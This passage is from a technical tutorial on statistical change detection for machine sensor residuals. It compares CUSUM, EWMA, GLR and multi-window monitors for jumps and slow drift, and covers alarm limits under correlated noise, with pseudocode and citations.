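For the smallest jump, the formula gives a delay more than twice that of the better chart. It calculates when the average evidence reaches the limit, but noise can push a statistic over the limit earlier, and after a small jump there are many samples in which this can happen. Also, ln(g) is more evidence than some charts require to signal. The limit of 5.62 on the CUSUM above corresponds to evidence of 5.62, whereas ln(1,730) is 7.46.

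A CUSUM detects a shift more slowly when it is designed for the wrong jump size. *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts* (Han and Tsung, 2005) derives the first-order delay for a CUSUM designed for a jump of δ when the actual shift settles at μ. If μ is more than half of δ, the delay is h/(μ − δ/2). With a design jump of 1 sigma and one false alarm per g = 1,000,000 samples, h is roughly 13.8, so an actual shift of 0.6 sigma takes 13.8/0.1 = 138 samples to detect. The GLR needs no design value and takes 2·ln(g)/μ², or 77 samples. If μ is less than half of δ, the CUSUM's sum falls on average even during the fault, so an alarm requires a chance run of high samples, and the delay grows as a power of g instead of its logarithm.

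Han and Tsung prove that, when the false-alarm interval is very long, the GLR detects every final shift faster than the CUSUM does, except the shift that the CUSUM targets. Their simulations, with an interval of about 870 samples, partly contradict this. In one set, the mean jumped and then decayed to a quarter of its initial shift, as can happen when feedback corrects part of a fault. For an initial shift of 4 sigma, a GLR that allowed for this pattern took 1.76 samples and the CUSUM took 2.62. For an initial shift of 0.25 sigma, the CUSUM was faster, at 526 samples against 679, though even 526 is slow when false alarms come about every 870 samples. Han and Tsung attribute the CUSUM's advantage there to a false-alarm interval too short for the theory to apply.

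### The delay after a ramp

The same argument works for a ramp of slope s, in sigma per sample, but the evidence grows much faster with time. The i-th sample after the onset has mean s·i and adds s²i²/2 to the evidence on average. Over n samples the total is about s²n³/6, because the sum of the first n squares is about n³/3. Setting this equal to ln(g) gives

n = (6·ln(g)/s²)^(1/3)

In the running example, with s = 0.001 and g = 1,000,000, this is the cube root of 82.9 million, or 436 samples. By then the mean has moved 0.44 sigma. The single-sample limit took about 2,060 samples, by which point the mean had moved 2.1 sigma.

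Cao and colleagues prove that, to first order for large g, no detector has a shorter worst-case average delay than this. Their general bound is (ln(g)/I)^(1/q) for evidence that grows as I·n^q. A jump has q = 1 and I = d²/2, and a ramp has q = 3 and I = s²/6. The ramp GLR achieves the bound without knowing the slope if it searches back further than the delay, which is 436 samples here. A search of 1,000 samples is long enough for ramps as slow as about 0.0003 sigma per sample. A shorter search saves computation but slows the detection of the slowest drifts.

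Raising the false-alarm interval g from a thousand samples to a million doubles ln(g). To first order, this doubles the detection delay for a jump but lengthens the delay for a ramp by only 26%, because the ramp delay grows as the cube root of ln(g). A designer who cares only about slow drift can therefore set a high limit with little added delay. Halving the ramp's slope lengthens the delay by about 59%, although the mean has moved less by the time of the alarm.

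Detection is also faster when several sensors drift together. In the formula, s² becomes the sum of their squared slopes, each measured in units of that sensor's noise, so eight equally affected sensors halve the delay. However, the affected sensors are seldom known. Cao and colleagues simulated 100 sensors, of which 10 drifted by 0.01 sigma per sample, with a false-alarm interval of 5,000 samples. Their method took 54 samples on average to detect the drift, compared with a first-order value of 37 when the ten sensors are known. A variant that estimates from the data which sensors are affected took 39.

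### The best single window

A plain moving average can come close to this bound if its window suits the slope. Suppose that the drift began T samples ago and that T is at least as long as the window, n. The window then contains only drifting samples, and their mean is about s·(T − n/2), because the average of a ramp lies half a window behind its latest value. The noise in the average is 1/√n. The expected average reaches the limit when

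s·(T − n/2)·√n = z, so T = n/2 + z/(s·√n)

The first term is the lag, which grows with the window. The second term is the time that the drift needs to stand out from the noise, and it shrinks as the window grows. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to n to zero:

1/2 − z/(2·s·n^(3/2)) = 0, so n = (z/s)^(2/3)

At this window length, z/(s·√n) equals n, so the delay is n/2 + n = 1.5·n. With the limit of 4.89 from the running example and a slope of 0.001, the best window is 4,890^(2/3) = 288 samples, or just under five minutes. The delay is then 432 seconds.

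This is four seconds less than the first-order value of 436 seconds for the best possible detector, but both numbers are approximations and the difference is not meaningful. They use different limits, since a chance of one in a million per window gives z = 4.89, while evidence of ln(g) corresponds to z = √(2·13.8) = 5.26. With z = 5.26, the moving average takes about 453 seconds, 4% more than the bound. Neighbouring windows also share almost all of their samples, so false alarms cluster, and the gap between clusters is longer than a million samples. Both calculations also use the average path and leave out early alarms caused by noise.

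The exact window length matters little near the optimum. If n is larger than T, the window still contains samples from before the drift, and the delay becomes √(2·z·√n/s).

| Window, in samples | Approximate delay at 0.001 sigma per sample |
|---|---|
| 100 | 539 |
| 288 | 432 |
| 1,000 | 556 |
| 10,000 | 989 |

A window about a third of the best length, or three and a half times the best length, adds less than 30% to the detection delay. Larger errors add more. If the drift is ten times slower than expected, the 288-sample window takes about 3,000 seconds to detect it, while the best window for that slope (1,337 samples) takes about 2,000. The approximation is less accurate for windows much too short. For single samples it gives 4,890 seconds, more than double the 2,060 from the exact calculation, because noise triggers most of those alarms long before the mean reaches the limit.

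### Control charts compared under linear drift

Statisticians have studied how control charts perform under drift since at least the 1980s. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991), the basis for the earlier check on single-sample limits, also covered EWMA charts, CUSUM charts and "runs rules", which raise an alarm when several recent samples fall on the same side. The table shows the average number of samples to an alarm. The figures for single-sample limits and for a runs rule (four out of five samples beyond 1.14 sigma) come from Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*. The EWMA figures, which are for a false-alarm interval of 465 samples, come from Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*.

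| Slope, in sigma per sample | Single-sample limit | Four-of-five rule | EWMA, λ = 0.133 | EWMA, λ = 0.25 | EWMA, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0056 | 137 | 105 | 77.0 | 85.9 | 103 |
| 0.01 | 96.0 | 73.3 | 54.2 | 59.7 | 71.2 |
| 0.1 | 19.1 | 15.5 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 3.35 | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.27 | 3.07 |

The EWMA with the longest memory was fastest up to a slope of 0.1. The middle one was fastest from about 0.13 to 0.32, and the one with the shortest memory from about 0.42 upwards. At small slopes, the four-of-five rule cut the single-sample delay by roughly a quarter, about as much as the EWMA with λ = 0.5 did.

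F. F. Gan's three EWMA charts from the first section, which have a false-alarm interval of 500 samples, show the same pattern at other slopes. The chart with λ = 0.047 was fastest up to a slope of 0.01. At 0.05 it nearly tied with the λ = 0.242 chart, taking 21.9 samples against 21.8. At a slope of 1, the λ = 0.676 chart was fastest, at 4.1 samples. At a slope of 0.0001, even the fastest chart took 424 samples, not much less than the 500 between false alarms. Gan's CUSUM chart with k = 0.25 took 187 samples at a slope of 0.001 and 52 at 0.01, but it detects only upward drift, so its delays are not directly comparable with those of his two-sided EWMA charts.

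Changliang Zou, Yukun Liu and Zhaojun Wang made that comparison on equal terms in 2009. Their charts in the next table all detect only upward drift and have a false-alarm interval of about 1,730. The delays are again from Knoth's help pages, and the last column uses the cube-root formula.

| Slope, in sigma per sample | EWMA, λ = 0.035 | EWMA, λ = 0.23 | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | CUSUM, k = 0.75 | First-order formula |
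|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 317 | 440 | 345 | 470 | 564 |
| 0.001 | 215 | 297 | 231 | 317 | 355 |
| 0.01 | 55.6 | 66.1 | 56.9 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| 0.1 | 15.5 | 13.8 | 15.4 | 14.2 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 4.67 | 3.43 | 4.63 | 3.45 | 3.55 |

The best EWMA detected drift sooner than the best CUSUM at each of these slopes, by 8% at the slowest and by less than 1% at the fastest. Tuning mattered more than the type of chart. At a slope of 0.001, using the worse-tuned EWMA instead of the better-tuned one added 38% to the delay, while using the better-tuned CUSUM instead added only 7%. The shortest delay at 0.05 was 21.1 samples, from an EWMA with λ = 0.11 that the table leaves out.

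Even the small advantage of the EWMA may come from the settings. At a slope of 0.001, the CUSUM with k = 0.25 raises its alarm after 231 samples on average, when the mean has moved 0.23 sigma. That is still below the allowance k, so a smaller k might well have been faster. For jumps, by contrast, Srivastava and Wu found in *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift* that even an optimally designed EWMA is less efficient than the CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure when false alarms are rare.

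The cube-root formula overestimates the best delay by 65% at a slope of 0.001 and by about 3% at a slope of 1. The running example's 436 seconds is therefore probably too high, but it is unclear by how much because the example's false-alarm interval is almost 600 times longer. The longer interval also favours longer memories than those in the tables. A z of 3.25 suits one upward false alarm in 1,730 samples, and raising it to 4.89 lengthens the best window by about 31%.

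Most of these calculations start the drift at the first sample, with the statistic still at zero, but this has little effect on the results. For an EWMA with λ = 0.1 and a slope of 0.1, Knoth's simulations gave an average delay of 12.99 samples when the drift began at the first sample and 12.78 when it began after 50 normal samples.

### A GLR for jumps or for ramps

The GLR doesn't require choosing λ or k, but the designer still has to decide whether to design it for jumps or ramps. *A Generalized Likelihood Ratio Control Chart for Monitoring the Process Mean* (Xu, Wang and Reynolds, 2013) presents a GLR chart for linear drift. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation on the same chart, compares it with a CUSUM, a chart that weights evidence by an expected drift pattern, and the jump GLR. When the change was a linear drift, the drift chart detected it sooner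 than the jump GLR and estimated its onset better over a wide range of slopes.

In simulations of 100 sensors, Cao and colleagues also found that the ramp GLR estimated the onset of a ramp much better than a jump GLR did, but it detected ramps only slightly faster.

The moving-average calculation explains why the gain in speed is small. On a ramp, the jump GLR reaches its maximum over the latest two-thirds of the samples since the onset, which is the best window derived above. Its delay is therefore about 4% longer than the bound for ramps. The calculation does not support the claim by Cao and colleagues that the jump GLR is asymptotically optimal for ramps too, but a 4% gap would be hard to see in a simulation with a few hundred runs.

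The same calculation shows why the onset estimates are poor. If a jump GLR places the onset at the start of the latest two-thirds of the drift, its estimate is late by a third of the time since the drift began. After 450 seconds of drift, the estimate is 150 seconds late.

After the alarm, accurate estimates of the onset and slope help an operator predict how long the machine will last. Cao and colleagues used both to predict the life of simulated aircraft engines from 21 sensors, with an average error of around 10% of the actual life. Raising the alarm limit delayed the alarm but made the predictions more accurate, because the monitor had more data on the drift when it estimated the slope.

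## Combining short and long windows

A 288-sample average suits the drift in the running example, but it takes about 14 samples to react to the 6-sigma jump. A drift a hundred times slower needs a window of about 6,200 samples. Engineers can therefore run several statistics on the same residuals and raise an alarm when any one of them crosses its limit. Each added statistic adds false alarms, so every limit has to rise a little to keep the total at the level the operator wants.

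### Dividing the false-alarm budget

The operator in the example accepts one false alarm per million samples. If a monitor checks two averages at every sample, the chance that at least one crosses its limit by accident is at most the sum of their separate chances. Allowing each average one false alarm per two million samples therefore keeps the total rate within what the operator accepts.

Suppose a monitor uses windows of 1 and 300 samples and splits the allowed false-alarm chance equally between them. Halving the chance for each window raises its limit from 4.89 to 5.03 sigma. After the 6-sigma jump, the chance that each sample crosses the limit falls from 87% to 83%, so the average delay rises from 1.15 to 1.20 samples. For the drift, the formula from the last section gives a delay of 300/2 + 5.03/(0.001·√300) = 440 seconds, compared with 432 seconds if the 300-sample window had the whole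 false-alarm chance to itself.

This pair is slow to detect changes between the two extremes. After a lasting jump of 1 sigma, the 300-sample average takes 87 samples to reach its alarm limit, about three times the 28 that the first-order formula gives for the best detector.

Windows that double in length cover the time scales between the shortest and longest. With fifteen windows, from 1, 2 and 4 up to 16,384 samples, each gets a fifteenth of the false-alarm budget, which raises the limit to 5.40. The 256-sample window then detects the drift after 256/2 + 5.40/(0.001·16) = 465 seconds. The 8,192-sample window detects a drift a hundred times slower after about 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours), when the mean has moved 0.1 sigma. A single-sample limit would take about 89,000 seconds (just over a day), and the mean would have moved 0.89 sigma by then. The 6-sigma jump still causes an alarm at the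 first sample 73% of the time, and the two-sample window catches nearly all the rest one sample later.

### Why the extra windows cost so little

The tail of the normal distribution shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2), so dividing a false-alarm chance by K raises the limit only from z to about √(z² + 2·ln K). For K = 15 this gives 5.42, close to the exact 5.40. With the best window length, the delay in detecting a ramp grows as z^(2/3), so a 10% higher limit adds about 7% to the delay.

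When window lengths are limited to powers of two, one of the windows still detects a ramp of any slope with a delay within 3% of the shortest, provided that the best length lies inside the range. For jumps, the delay can be up to 41% longer than the shortest, because a window that is slightly too short never reaches its limit on average and the next one is twice as long.

Equal division is also conservative. An 8,192-sample average and a 16,384-sample average share half of the longer window's data, so they often raise false alarms together, but the sum of the chances counts both. Successive values of a long average are also almost identical, so its false alarms come in clusters. A standard approximation for moving averages gives a gap of roughly 2.8 million samples between clusters for the fifteen windows, even without allowing for the overlap between windows. The limit could therefore drop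 to about 5.2. Simulation can find such a limit, but it would only cut the drift delay from 465 to about 453 seconds.

An unequal split also slows drift detection only slightly. If the single-sample limit gets 90% of the budget and the other fourteen windows share the rest, the average delay in detecting the jump falls from 1.27 to 1.14 samples, while the delay for the drift rises from 465 to 490 seconds. With ten residuals instead of one, there are 150 tests, the common limit is 5.80, and the delay for the drift is again about 490 seconds.

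The length of the baseline limits the longest window more than the false-alarm budget does. Under the earlier rule, the baseline must be a hundred times as long as the longest window, so a window of 16,384 samples needs a baseline of 1.6 million samples, or 19 days in each operating mode.

### A single-sample limit with a CUSUM, or two CUSUMs

The oldest combinations need almost no memory. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) cites charts from 1977 and 1982 that pair a single-sample limit with a CUSUM, and several later schemes that run multiple CUSUMs with different allowances.

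In the running example, the single-sample limit uses half the false-alarm budget and stays at 5.03. The other half is split equally between two sums, one for upward and one for downward changes, so each is allowed one false alarm per four million samples. A limit of ln(4,000,000) = 15.2 on the evidence guarantees this. For a design jump of d sigma, the evidence is d times the sum, so the limit on the sum is h = 15.2/d.

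On a ramp of slope s, the sum starts to grow on average once the mean exceeds the allowance k, and it then needs another √(2h/s) samples:

T = k/s + √(2h/s)

A design jump of 0.3 sigma gives k = 0.15, h = 50.7 and a delay of 150 + 318 = 468 seconds. With the more familiar k = 0.5, the delay would be 674 seconds, because the mean takes 500 seconds just to exceed the allowance.

A second CUSUM can replace the single-sample limit. With k = 1.5 and h = 5.07, it detects the 6-sigma jump in 1.7 samples on average, slightly later than the single-sample limit. It detects a 3-sigma jump in about 3.4 samples, while the single-sample limit and the slow CUSUM together need about 15. The second CUSUM is therefore the better choice if moderate jumps are likely, and the single-sample limit is better if large jumps are dangerous.

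### A bank of EWMAs

A generalized EWMA runs averages with many smoothing constants, divides each by its own standard deviation and compares the largest with one limit. In *A generalized EWMA control chart and its comparison with the optimal EWMA*, Han and Tsung (2004) compared this chart with three others for false-alarm intervals that grow without limit. It detected a jump of any size faster than an EWMA tuned for one design jump. It was also faster than a CUSUM except when the jump was between 0.78 and 1.38 times the CUSUM's design value. The GLR was the fastest except at the design value, as in their later comparison with the CUSUM. These limiting results apply to jumps, and the rankings can reverse at practical false-alarm intervals, as they did for the CUSUM and the GLR in the last section's simulations.

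Fifteen EWMAs can replace the fifteen doubling windows. A smoothing constant of λ = 2/(n + 1) gives an EWMA the same noise as an n-sample window and, once the drift has lasted long enough, the same lag. The monitor then stores 15 numbers instead of about 16,000. Its delays differ slightly because an EWMA never drops old samples completely.

The table compares the designs at the same false-alarm budget and gives all delays in samples. For the slowest drift, the formulas overstate the delay of three designs because noise triggers many of the alarms before the average path reaches the limit, so the table lists those delays as upper bounds.

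| Design | Numbers stored | Jump of 6 sigma | Jump of 1 sigma | Drift of 0.001 sigma per sample | Drift of 0.00001 sigma per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sample limit | 0 | 1.15 | 20,000 | 2,060 | 89,000 |
| Windows of 1 and 300 | 300 | 1.2 | 87 | 440 | under 29,000 |
| Single-sample limit and CUSUM (k = 0.15) | 2 | 1.2 | 60 | 468 | under 18,200 |
| Two CUSUMs (k = 0.15 and 1.5) | 4 | 1.7 | 60 | 468 | under 18,200 |
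| Fifteen doubling windows | 16,384 | 1.3 | 31 | 465 | 10,000 |
| Fifteen EWMAs | 15 | 1.3 | 36 | 450 | 9,700 |

All the combined designs detect the drift in the running example about equally well, but the doubling windows and the EWMAs are clearly better when drift is much slower than expected.

### Doubling windows with little memory

A monitor can compute the average of the last n samples from two running totals, the current one and the one from n samples ago. When the window lengths are fixed at 1, 2, 4 and so on, the older total for each window changes at every step, so the monitor has to store every total back to the start of the longest window. This is practical for a longest window of 16,384 samples, but not for one meant to grow with the record.

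Moen (2025), in *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection*, solves this by keeping the stored totals fixed and letting the window lengths change. At sample 9, the monitor stores the totals up to samples 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, which give windows of 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 samples. At sample 10, it discards the total up to sample 6 and adds the total up to sample 9, so the windows become 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1 samples. After a million samples, it holds 38 totals. Memory and computation per sample grow with the logarithm of the record's length.

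For any change in the latter half of the record, at least one window contains only samples taken since the change and covers at least half of them, so it retains at least a fixed fraction of the signal. Moen proves that the detection delay after a jump has the best possible order of magnitude, and that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen value if the alarm limit rises slowly with time. This guarantee is stricter than a long interval between false alarms. In Moen's simulations, the loss compared with searching every possible onset appeared modest. The proof covers jumps in the mean of independent samples, but not ramps.

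In *gridcp*, Moen, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) provide the method as a free Python package with nine built-in tests, including tests for changes in variance. The package finds alarm limits by simulation, and a constant limit is often enough to meet a target false-alarm interval. Only one of the other packages they review offers this kind of calibration.

This method's standard test for the mean compares recent samples with all earlier ones, not with a frozen baseline. Once a drift has lasted for a large part of the record, the earlier samples contain it too, and the difference shrinks. The package accepts custom tests, so a designer can subtract the frozen baseline first and test only the recent total.

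### CUSUM and GLR with a limited window

An ordinary CUSUM needs a design jump. Xie and colleagues estimate the jump from the data instead. At each sample, the monitor averages the previous w residuals and raises the size of that average to a minimum value if it is smaller. The result, m, serves as the design jump for the newest residual:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1)) + m·x(t) − m²/2

The average leaves out the newest residual, so the same noise does not enter both m and x(t). Setting the limit on C to ln(g) guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least g samples.

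The window can be short because C retains the evidence from older samples. For normal noise and a jump of d sigma, Xie and colleagues' formula gives a best length of about √(2·ln(g))/d², which is 5 samples for a 1-sigma jump in the running example. A window-limited GLR, which searches only the latest w samples for the onset, needs a window at least as long as its delay, or 28 samples here. Xie and colleagues prove that their method matches, to first order, the CUSUM that is given the jump in advance, if w grows with the false-alarm interval but more slowly than ln(g).

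The best window length depends on the unknown jump, so they also run all lengths from 1 to W in parallel, with a common limit of ln(W·g). For W = 15 and g = 1,000,000, the limit rises from ln(g) = 13.8 to 16.5. Detection then requires 20% more evidence, which to first order makes the delay 20% longer for a jump. The cube-root formula suggests that the delay for a ramp grows by only 6%.

In their simulations of a 1-sigma jump, the parallel version with 15 windows came close to the best single window. A GLR searching 30 samples was faster than either, while one searching only 10 was much slower. For a jump of 0.3 sigma, the window-limited CUSUM was faster than the GLR. They count the work per sample as proportional to w for one window, W for the parallel version and w² for the GLR. But for a shift in a normal mean, running totals make the GLR's work proportional to w too, so the reduction in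 work compared with the GLR matters mainly for more complicated distributions.

The minimum value of m delays the detection of slow drift. While m is at its minimum, the evidence grows on average only after the mean has passed half that value. With a minimum of 0.1 sigma, the drift in the example reaches 0.05 sigma in 50 seconds, but a drift a hundred times slower takes 5,000 seconds. Xie and colleagues did not test ramps.

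### Comparing the newest data with the oldest

Bastian and Kutta (2025), in *TWIN*, compare two windows of about equal length at opposite ends of the record. The record consists of N baseline samples and k monitored ones. For each length ℓ up to half the record (and no longer than k), the monitor subtracts the sum of the latest ℓ samples from the sum of the first ℓ. If ℓ is shorter than the baseline, it uses ℓ times the baseline average in place of the first sum. It then divides the size of the difference by

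√ℓ · [√ln(20 + N/ℓ) + √ln(20 + (N + k)/N)]

and compares the largest result with one limit.

The factor √ℓ allows for noise. The logarithms, which replace equal division of the budget, make the effective limit higher for short windows because a record contains more separate short windows than long ones. They also raise all the limits slowly as monitoring continues. With 1,000 baseline samples and 1,000 monitored ones, the limit for single samples is 25% higher than the limit for windows of 1,000 samples.

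Bastian and Kutta, like Moen, control the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They prove that the detection delay after a jump of fixed size grows only as a power of the logarithm of the record's length, and that the weights above give the delay the best possible order. The delay grows much faster in many commonly used methods that start from a baseline. In Bastian and Kutta's simulations with 100 baseline samples, 2,000 monitored samples and a jump of 0.5 sigma after the 1,600th monitored sample, TWIN raised an alarm in every run, while five other methods that start from a baseline each did so in at most 8% of runs.

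TWIN had mixed results against a method that Yu and colleagues published in 2023, with limits adjusted to give equal false-alarm rates. For a jump of 0.25 sigma that occurred 400 samples into monitoring, TWIN detected 96% of changes with a median delay of about 315 samples, while the 2023 method detected 72% with a median delay of about 387. For a jump of 0.5 sigma, both methods detected every change, but TWIN took 96 samples and the 2023 method took 78.

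When the noise had frequent outliers, the standard version raised false alarms in 99% of runs with a 100-sample baseline, although its target was 5%. An adaptive version reduced the rate to 1.8%. It measures the length of a window by its share of the squared deviations, so a window with a large outlier counts as longer and gets a higher limit.

Comparing with the oldest data should help detect slow drift, since the reference does not follow the signal as a rolling baseline does. But when ℓ exceeds N, the reference includes monitored samples, which may already have drifted. Bastian and Kutta tested only jumps. The published statistic also uses every window length up to half the record, so its memory and computation keep growing unless the designer skips some lengths or caps them.

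### When one GLR test is the better choice

The jump GLR is a multi-window monitor. It divides each moving average by that average's standard deviation, and its statistic is half the square of the largest result. A GLR limit of 14.6 is therefore the same as a limit of 5.40 on the scaled moving averages of every length. On a plot of the running total, this limit forms a parabola that opens backwards from the newest point, and the monitor raises an alarm when the earlier path leaves the parabola. The fifteen doubling windows check the path against the same parabola at fifteen points.

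In *New CUSUM Charts, the GLR Procedure and the Parabolic Mask*, Knoth (2023) compared the GLR procedure with the "step CUSUM", a recent chart that combines two kinds of sequential test. The GLR procedure performed better at similar alarm limits, and Knoth recommends using it more in routine monitoring.

Designers should set the limit for a monitor that uses all 16,384 window lengths by simulation, which gives a lower limit than splitting the false-alarm budget equally among the lengths. An equal split would give a limit of 6.54 and a delay of about 525 seconds in detecting drift, which is far too cautious because the averages are nearly identical.

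A single generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test is the simpler choice for a few signals at a modest sampling rate, when one frozen baseline and one kind of change cover the likely faults. It leaves no gaps between window lengths and estimates the onset of a jump directly. At one sample a second, its 16,384 comparisons per sample take little computation. For 100 signals at 1,000 samples a second, it needs 1.6 billion comparisons a second, while the doubling windows need 1.5 million.

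Faster algorithms reduce this load. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) shows how to discard onsets that can no longer produce the maximum. It also reports that the work per sample fluctuates and has no upper bound, which is awkward for a controller with a fixed deadline. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) addresses this by checking fewer of the remaining onsets at each step. *focus and focus-cpt* (2026) provides this family of tests in R and Python.

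Separate windows are better when different time scales need different treatment. A designer may want a rolling baseline for sudden faults and a frozen one for slow drift (discussed in the section on baselines). The designer may also want separate limits, because correlated noise affects long averages more than short ones.

### Past, present and near future in one architecture

The windows described so far cover past values of a single residual. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) propose an architecture that monitors more of the model and also looks ahead. They argue that one wrong prediction rarely causes an accident in a well-designed system, because no single failure should be able to cause one. They consider a persistent error more dangerous because other failures have more time to occur alongside it.

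Their monitor runs beside the model and receives its inputs, its outputs and readings from probes on its internal states. It applies checks on three time scales:

- Present-time monitoring checks whether the current value lies within its permitted range.
- Near-past monitoring looks for patterns over a recent window, such as an output that begins to oscillate while staying in range.
- Near-future monitoring extends the current trend to see whether it will soon leave the range.

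A separate controller combines the model's output with the monitor's result to produce a "safe output". The monitor must not share a dangerous failure mode with the model, and its complexity should match how critical the model's task is.

The evidence so far covers only a small part of this design. Kaakai and Raffi built present-time checks for a classifier that judges photographs of welds at a Renault plant. The checks flag images that are too dark, too bright or blurred. LNE, a French testing laboratory, evaluated them on 11,000 images. They caught 90 to 100% of the images with medium or strong disturbances, depending on the type of disturbance, but 21 to 32% of alarms were false. That share depends on the proportion of bad images in the test. If the ratio of bad to good images were ten times lower in the plant than in the test, the share of false alarms for the worst check would rise from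 32% to about 82%.

Kaakai and Raffi report no results for the near-past checks, the near-future checks or the combined monitor, which were still in development, so their work does not test whether combining the time scales helps. They also did not probe the classifier's internal states. A weld classifier is not a controller, and its errors don't feed back into its next input.

The architecture also leaves the slowest changes to a separate offline function, which detects drift in the data, collects operating records and can adjust the online monitor's settings. Extending a trend can detect these changes online only if the window is long. The slope of a straight line fitted to n samples has a standard error of about √12/n^1.5 sigma per sample. For the drift of 0.001 sigma per sample, the error equals the slope at 229 samples and falls to a tenth of the slope at about 1,060.

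### A monitor in pseudocode

The following monitor uses the fifteen doubling windows on one residual, with a frozen baseline and equal division of the budget.

```
SETTINGS
  mu, sigma  = baseline average and standard deviation (frozen)
  lengths    = 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., 16384
  budget     = 0.000001            # false alarms per sample
  share      = budget / 15
  limit      = z such that a standard normal value falls
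               outside -z..z with probability share      # 5.40

START
  t = 0
  total = 0
  sums = circular list of 16385 numbers
  sums[0] = 0

FOR EACH NEW RESIDUAL r
  if r is missing or invalid:
      report "signal lost" and wait for the next residual
  x = (r - mu) / sigma
  x = max(-8, min(8, x))           # clip extreme values
  t = t + 1
  total = total + x
  sums[t mod 16385] = total

  crossed = empty list
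  for each n in lengths with n <= t:
      z = (total - sums[(t - n) mod 16385]) / sqrt(n)
      if |z| > limit:
          add (n, z, z / sqrt(n)) to crossed

  if crossed is not empty:
      raise alarm and report t and crossed
```

Clipping keeps one faulty reading from blocking the long windows. Without clipping, a glitch of 1,000 sigma would add 1,000/128 = 7.8 to the longest window's statistic and could hold it above the limit for four and a half hours. A glitch clipped to 8 sigma still triggers an alarm in the one-sample window and usually in the two-sample window, but it adds only 0.06 to the longest window's statistic.

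The running total needs 64-bit numbers. If the residual stayed 1 sigma too high for a year, the total would reach about 30 million. At that size, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so rounding would erase small residuals. At 64 bits, the list takes 131 kilobytes per signal.

On a small processor, fifteen exponentially weighted moving averages (EWMAs) can replace the list. For each window length n, the monitor sets λ = 2/(n + 1), updates E = E + λ·(x − E), and compares z = E·√n with the same limit.

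Each entry in the alarm report gives a window length, the statistic and the average shift over that window. If the statistic crosses its threshold in short windows first, the change was probably sudden. If it crosses only in windows of thousands of samples, the change was probably slow or very small. When a shift is growing steadily, its current size is larger than the reported average.

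## Setting alarm limits that hold on real data

The limits so far assume independent, normally distributed samples and an accurate baseline. Machine data rarely meet all three conditions. A motor that is warm now will still be warm a second later, so a high residual usually follows another high one, and averaging removes less noise than the formulas predict.

### What correlation does to a limit

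A common model for such noise is first-order correlation:

x(t) = φ·x(t−1) + e(t)

Here e is independent noise and φ is the correlation between neighbouring samples. With φ = 0.9, residuals ten samples apart still have a correlation of 0.35.

For a long window, the variance of the average is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times its value for independent samples. With φ = 0.9 this factor is 19, so the standard deviation is √19 = 4.36 times the value assumed by the textbook limit. A nominal limit of 4.89 sigma is then effectively 4.89/4.36 = 1.12 sigma, and the average lies beyond it about 26% of the time even when nothing is wrong. The effect is smaller for shorter windows.

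| Window, in samples | Variance compared with independent samples | The 4.89 limit acts like | Chance of lying beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.89 | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.55 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.60 | 0.9% |
| 16 | 9.8 | 1.56 | 12% |
| 256 | 18.3 | 1.14 | 25% |
| Very long | 19 | 1.12 | 26% |

*EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) adds measurement error to this noise model and finds that correlation can significantly change how both charts behave. It also provides tables for designing them. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* finds, in contrast, that the EWMA chart's ability to detect shifts is quite robust to correlation. But a chart that detects shifts well can still raise far too many false alarms if its limit comes from a table for independent data.

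The simplest remedy is to multiply each window's limit by the square root of its variance factor. This restores the false-alarm rate but slows detection. In the running example, the best window for a drift of 0.001 sigma a second grows from 288 to about 770 samples, and the delay from 432 to about 1,150 seconds. The baseline must grow in proportion to the window.

### Whitening the residuals

Whitening subtracts the part of each residual that the previous one predicts:

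w(t) = x(t) − 0.9·x(t−1)

The whitened values are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.44 sigma, so the textbook limits apply to them again.

But the subtraction also removes most of a lasting shift. *Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes* (Tang, 2011) examines this effect, which statisticians call forecast recovery. If the mean jumps by 1 sigma, the first whitened value also rises by 1 sigma. From the next sample on, the filter subtracts 90% of the shift, leaving 0.1 sigma.

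The loss is smaller than it looks because whitening shrinks the noise too. A remaining shift of 0.1 sigma is 0.23, or 1/√19, times the whitened noise. Whitening therefore reduces sensitivity to slow drift by as much as raising the limit does. It helps with sudden faults, but mainly at the first sample. A 3-sigma jump has a 98% chance of crossing the 4.89 limit at that sample, compared with 3% without whitening.

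Whitening affects a shift differently under other noise models. In Tang's six examples, the shift that remains in the whitened data ranges from nearly vanishing within 50 samples to growing to 1.6 times its original size. It nearly vanishes when the noise model has φ = 1, which describes a level that wanders freely. An engineer who fits such a model to a baseline that already contains drift will treat the drift as noise.

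Whitening also depends on φ staying constant. If φ rises to 0.95 while the filter still uses 0.9, the variance of long averages quadruples, and they fall outside the 4.89 limit about 1.4% of the time. A test for leftover dependence can reveal a poor fit. *Testing for Serial Independence via Auto Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2026) describes one that sets its limits by repeatedly simulating data from the fitted model and refitting the model to each simulated dataset, so the limits allow for errors in the fit.

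Down-sampling is easier but wasteful. Keeping only every 44th sample reduces the correlation to 1%, but it more than doubles the variance of an average over the same stretch of time.

### Resampling the baseline in blocks

Block resampling needs no noise model. An engineer cuts the baseline record into long blocks, each of which preserves the correlation inside it, and joins randomly chosen blocks into many artificial records. The engineer then runs the monitor on these records and raises the limits until false alarms are as rare as required.

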